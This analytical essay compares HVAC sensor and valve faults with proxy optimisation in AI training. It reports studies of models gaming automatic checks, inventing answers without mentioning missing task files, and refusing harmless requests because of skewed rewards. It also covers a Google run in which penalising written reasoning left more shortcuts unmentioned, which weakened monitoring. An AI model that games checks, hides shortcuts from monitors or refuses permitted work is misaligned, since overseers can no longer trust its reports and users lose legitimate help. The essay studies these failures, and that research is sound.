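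Another parallel is that a check can miss a failure when it relies on the same signal as the controller. A setpoint alarm uses the same biased sensor as the control loop, and a diagnostic rule that takes the current setpoint as correct will accept 51°F. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from language models, in which an automatic judge scored a system's explanations. A revised prompt raised the pass rate on one test of those explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because it adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects, which was the real task, did not change. Running the same judge again would only have confirmed the false improvement.

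### Worn parts and simple loops

One argument against comparing these failures to proxy optimisation is that a thermostat loop is too simple. It cannot detect that warming the sensor is easier than warming the room, and it could not use that information if it had it.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because an optimiser can exploit a flaw without understanding it. Wahi points out that keeping whichever outputs score highest can be enough. But the optimiser needs alternatives to choose from, including some that score well by exploiting the flaw. A PI loop with one valve has few such alternatives, while a program that writes code or plans a day's heating has many.

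Wear is a better objection to treating these failures as proxy optimisation. Valve seals erode, sensors age and damper linkages slip whether or not anyone optimises anything, and this damage creates the gap between proxy and goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, optimisation causes the gap. In many common faults, such as supply air temperatures that miss their setpoints, the system does not even meet the proxy target.

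A leaking valve would also waste energy under any objective. A controller whose objective included energy use might have cancelled some of the vault's surplus heat with cold outdoor air instead of chilled water when humidity allowed, which could have saved some of the electricity used for cooling. But hot water would still have leaked through the valve until someone repaired it, and gas made up about 60% of the estimated cost of the waste.

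### What happens when control gets tighter

A defender of the comparison can reply that optimisation is a matter of degree, and that a thermostat loop does a little, a reset more and a learning program more still. If the building cases belong on the same scale as AI systems, losses should grow as controllers optimise harder on the same faulty signal.

A biased sensor makes it possible to work this through with very simple controllers. Suppose air would leave a unit at 65°F without cooling, the target is 55°F, and the sensor reads 2°F too high. The loop therefore starts with a reading of 67°F and tries to lower it by 12°F. With the proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 in Åström and Murray's example, it leaves 50%, 33% and 17% of that change unmet, and adding an integral term leaves none:

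| Controller | Reading settles at | True air temperature | Distance from 55°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, gain 1 | 61°F | 59°F | 4°F |
| Proportional, gain 2 | 59°F | 57°F | 2°F |
| Proportional, gain 5 | 57°F | 55°F | 0°F |
| Proportional-integral | 55°F | 53°F | 2°F |

As control gets tighter, the reading improves at every step, but the true temperature improves only until the gain reaches 5 and then gets worse. People usually have this curve in mind when they talk about over-optimising a proxy, and it can arise without learning or search.

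But the result depends on the direction of the error. If the sensor reads 2°F too low, the true temperature ends up 6°F, 4.7°F, 3.3°F and 2°F from the target in the same four cases, so tighter control brings it closer each time. Wahi points out that an imperfect proxy can produce curves of different shapes. If a proxy score equals the true score plus a constant, it ranks every option correctly and selecting harder does no harm. A constant error in a temperature sensor is different, because it changes which temperature gets the best score.

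A fixed bias also does limited damage. Once the reading is on target, further effort cannot move the air more than 2°F from where it should be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove more generally that whether over-optimising is useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form) depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely if very large discrepancies are not too rare.

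A frozen sensor can make the air much colder than intended. Suppose the reading sticks at 58°F while the setpoint is 55°F. A proportional controller that opens the cooling valve by 10% for each degree of error will open it 30% and stop. An integral term keeps adding up the same 3°F error until the valve is fully open, and the air becomes as cold as the coil can make it. The integral term therefore does the most harm when the sensor is frozen, although it guarantees an accurate result when the sensor works. A rogue zone has a similar effect on a setpoint reset.

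Controllers that save energy by using the whole comfort band are also more vulnerable to sensor error, because they leave no margin for it. Suppose the band is 70°F to 76°F in summer and a room sensor reads 1°F too low. An ordinary loop with a setpoint of 73°F keeps the room at 74°F, which is still comfortable. A cost-minimising program lets the reading rise to 76°F, so the room reaches 77°F, which is outside the band.

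The prediction therefore seems right for some sensor errors and false requests, and wrong for most worn valves, bad ducts and leaky pipes. Wahi suggests a useful way to separate the two groups:

amplification = proxy gap after optimising − proxy gap before optimising

This subtraction is meaningful only if the proxy and the goal are on the same scale. Neither the field trials of learning controllers nor the simulations described earlier provide the numbers for it. Saad Saoud's simulation came closest, but it varied the sensor errors and not how hard the controller optimised. A proper test would give the same biased sensor to a PI loop, a predictive controller and a learning program, and measure the room temperatures with separate thermometers.

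The Indiana house is a reason not to expect a simple trend. Its learning controller left the occupants cold, apparently because it optimised its official score badly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a related theoretical problem, in which a reward that overrates a poor output may only slow learning because the program stalls near that output instead of moving on to better ones.

### Evidence from trained AI models

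Researchers have tested the prediction more directly in AI models, where they can vary the amount of training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a "scissor curve", in which the proxy reward rose during training while a separate measure steadily worsened. The gains in reward came disproportionately from outputs that exploited its flaws. For example, some models learned to refuse harmless requests because the reward penalised one kind of mistake more than the other.

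*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight situations in which a model can score well by doing something its users do not want. In one, the model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. An automatic check tests only for an answer in the right format. The model counts as gaming the check if it invents an answer and doesn't mention that the description was missing.

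They compared four pairs of models, each before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Averaged over the models, it rose by 43% in situations without coding and by 301% in those with coding, perhaps because much of the training used coding tasks.

This supports the prediction, with two reservations. These tests put the models in new situations, so the results show a habit carrying over rather than losses growing on one faulty signal. Some of the untrained models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, so part of the increase reflects greater ability.

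More reasoning effort when answering had a smaller effect. On average, every model gamed the tests more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases. Every model had at least one situation in which more effort led to less gaming.

Other results go against a simple rule that more training means more exploitation. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to use reinforcement learning to get models to exploit flawed tests of their code. The models learned to do so very slowly or not at all, unless the researchers explicitly told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the scores from a flawed test and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and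 Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so more capable models do not necessarily cheat more.

Reducing the optimisation pressure is not a complete remedy either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, observes that strong optimisation can turn small flaws in a proxy into systematic exploitation, but that weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable signal. The same is true of setpoint resets. At the Glendale hospital, slower steps would delay the effect of a humidity sensor stuck at 60%, but the setpoint would still reach its minimum.

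### Google's run with a penalty on written reasoning

A training run at Google is a closer comparison to a masked fault. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as talk of a shortcut, which is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

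Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% during training, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. Over the same period, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

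If the 26% increase means 26% more shortcuts, the numbers work out like this:

| For every 100 shortcuts at the start | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while its use of the telltale words fell by 61%. The model probably also used fewer of these words each time it mentioned a shortcut. Someone who monitored the run by counting them would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half when it was growing.

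That is very similar to the museum vault. In both cases, the signal people watched looked good while the underlying problem continued, and only a separate measurement revealed it. The evidence was the temperature rise across the unit for the vault and the solutions themselves for the model.

The important difference is that training changed the model, whereas the vault's controller followed the same rule before and after the valve began to leak. Shutting both water valves would have revealed that leak within minutes. In Google's run, the penalty changed how the model wrote its reasoning, which is the record a monitor would use. Removing the penalty would not by itself undo what the model had learned. The nearest building case is the PNNL software that "corrected" a healthy temperature sensor to agree with a faulty one, but an engineer could simply delete that correction.

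Google's run, unlike the vault, is also a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's strict sense. At the start, the model mentioned most of its shortcuts, so its words were a fairly good guide to its behaviour. The penalty applied to the words and made them a less reliable guide. In a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after the reasoning was hidden from the training signal, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions in Google's run.

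The comparison is less informative about the 26% increase. The quoted passage reports only what happened to mentions in the other run, so the model might have taken more shortcuts even without the penalty. The figures also don't show that the model meant to conceal anything, because training that favours reasoning without certain words can produce this pattern even if the model has no such aim.

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models it studied too weak to actively manipulate their proxies, but expected that later models might. Google's result does not settle whether any have done so, because it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

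Google uses the run to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Building owners can apply the same principle by keeping one thermometer that no control loop uses. This is easier for them than for AI developers, because a thermometer measures the room's temperature directly, while a test for shortcuts that a model does not mention can detect only those that leave recognisable traces in its solution.
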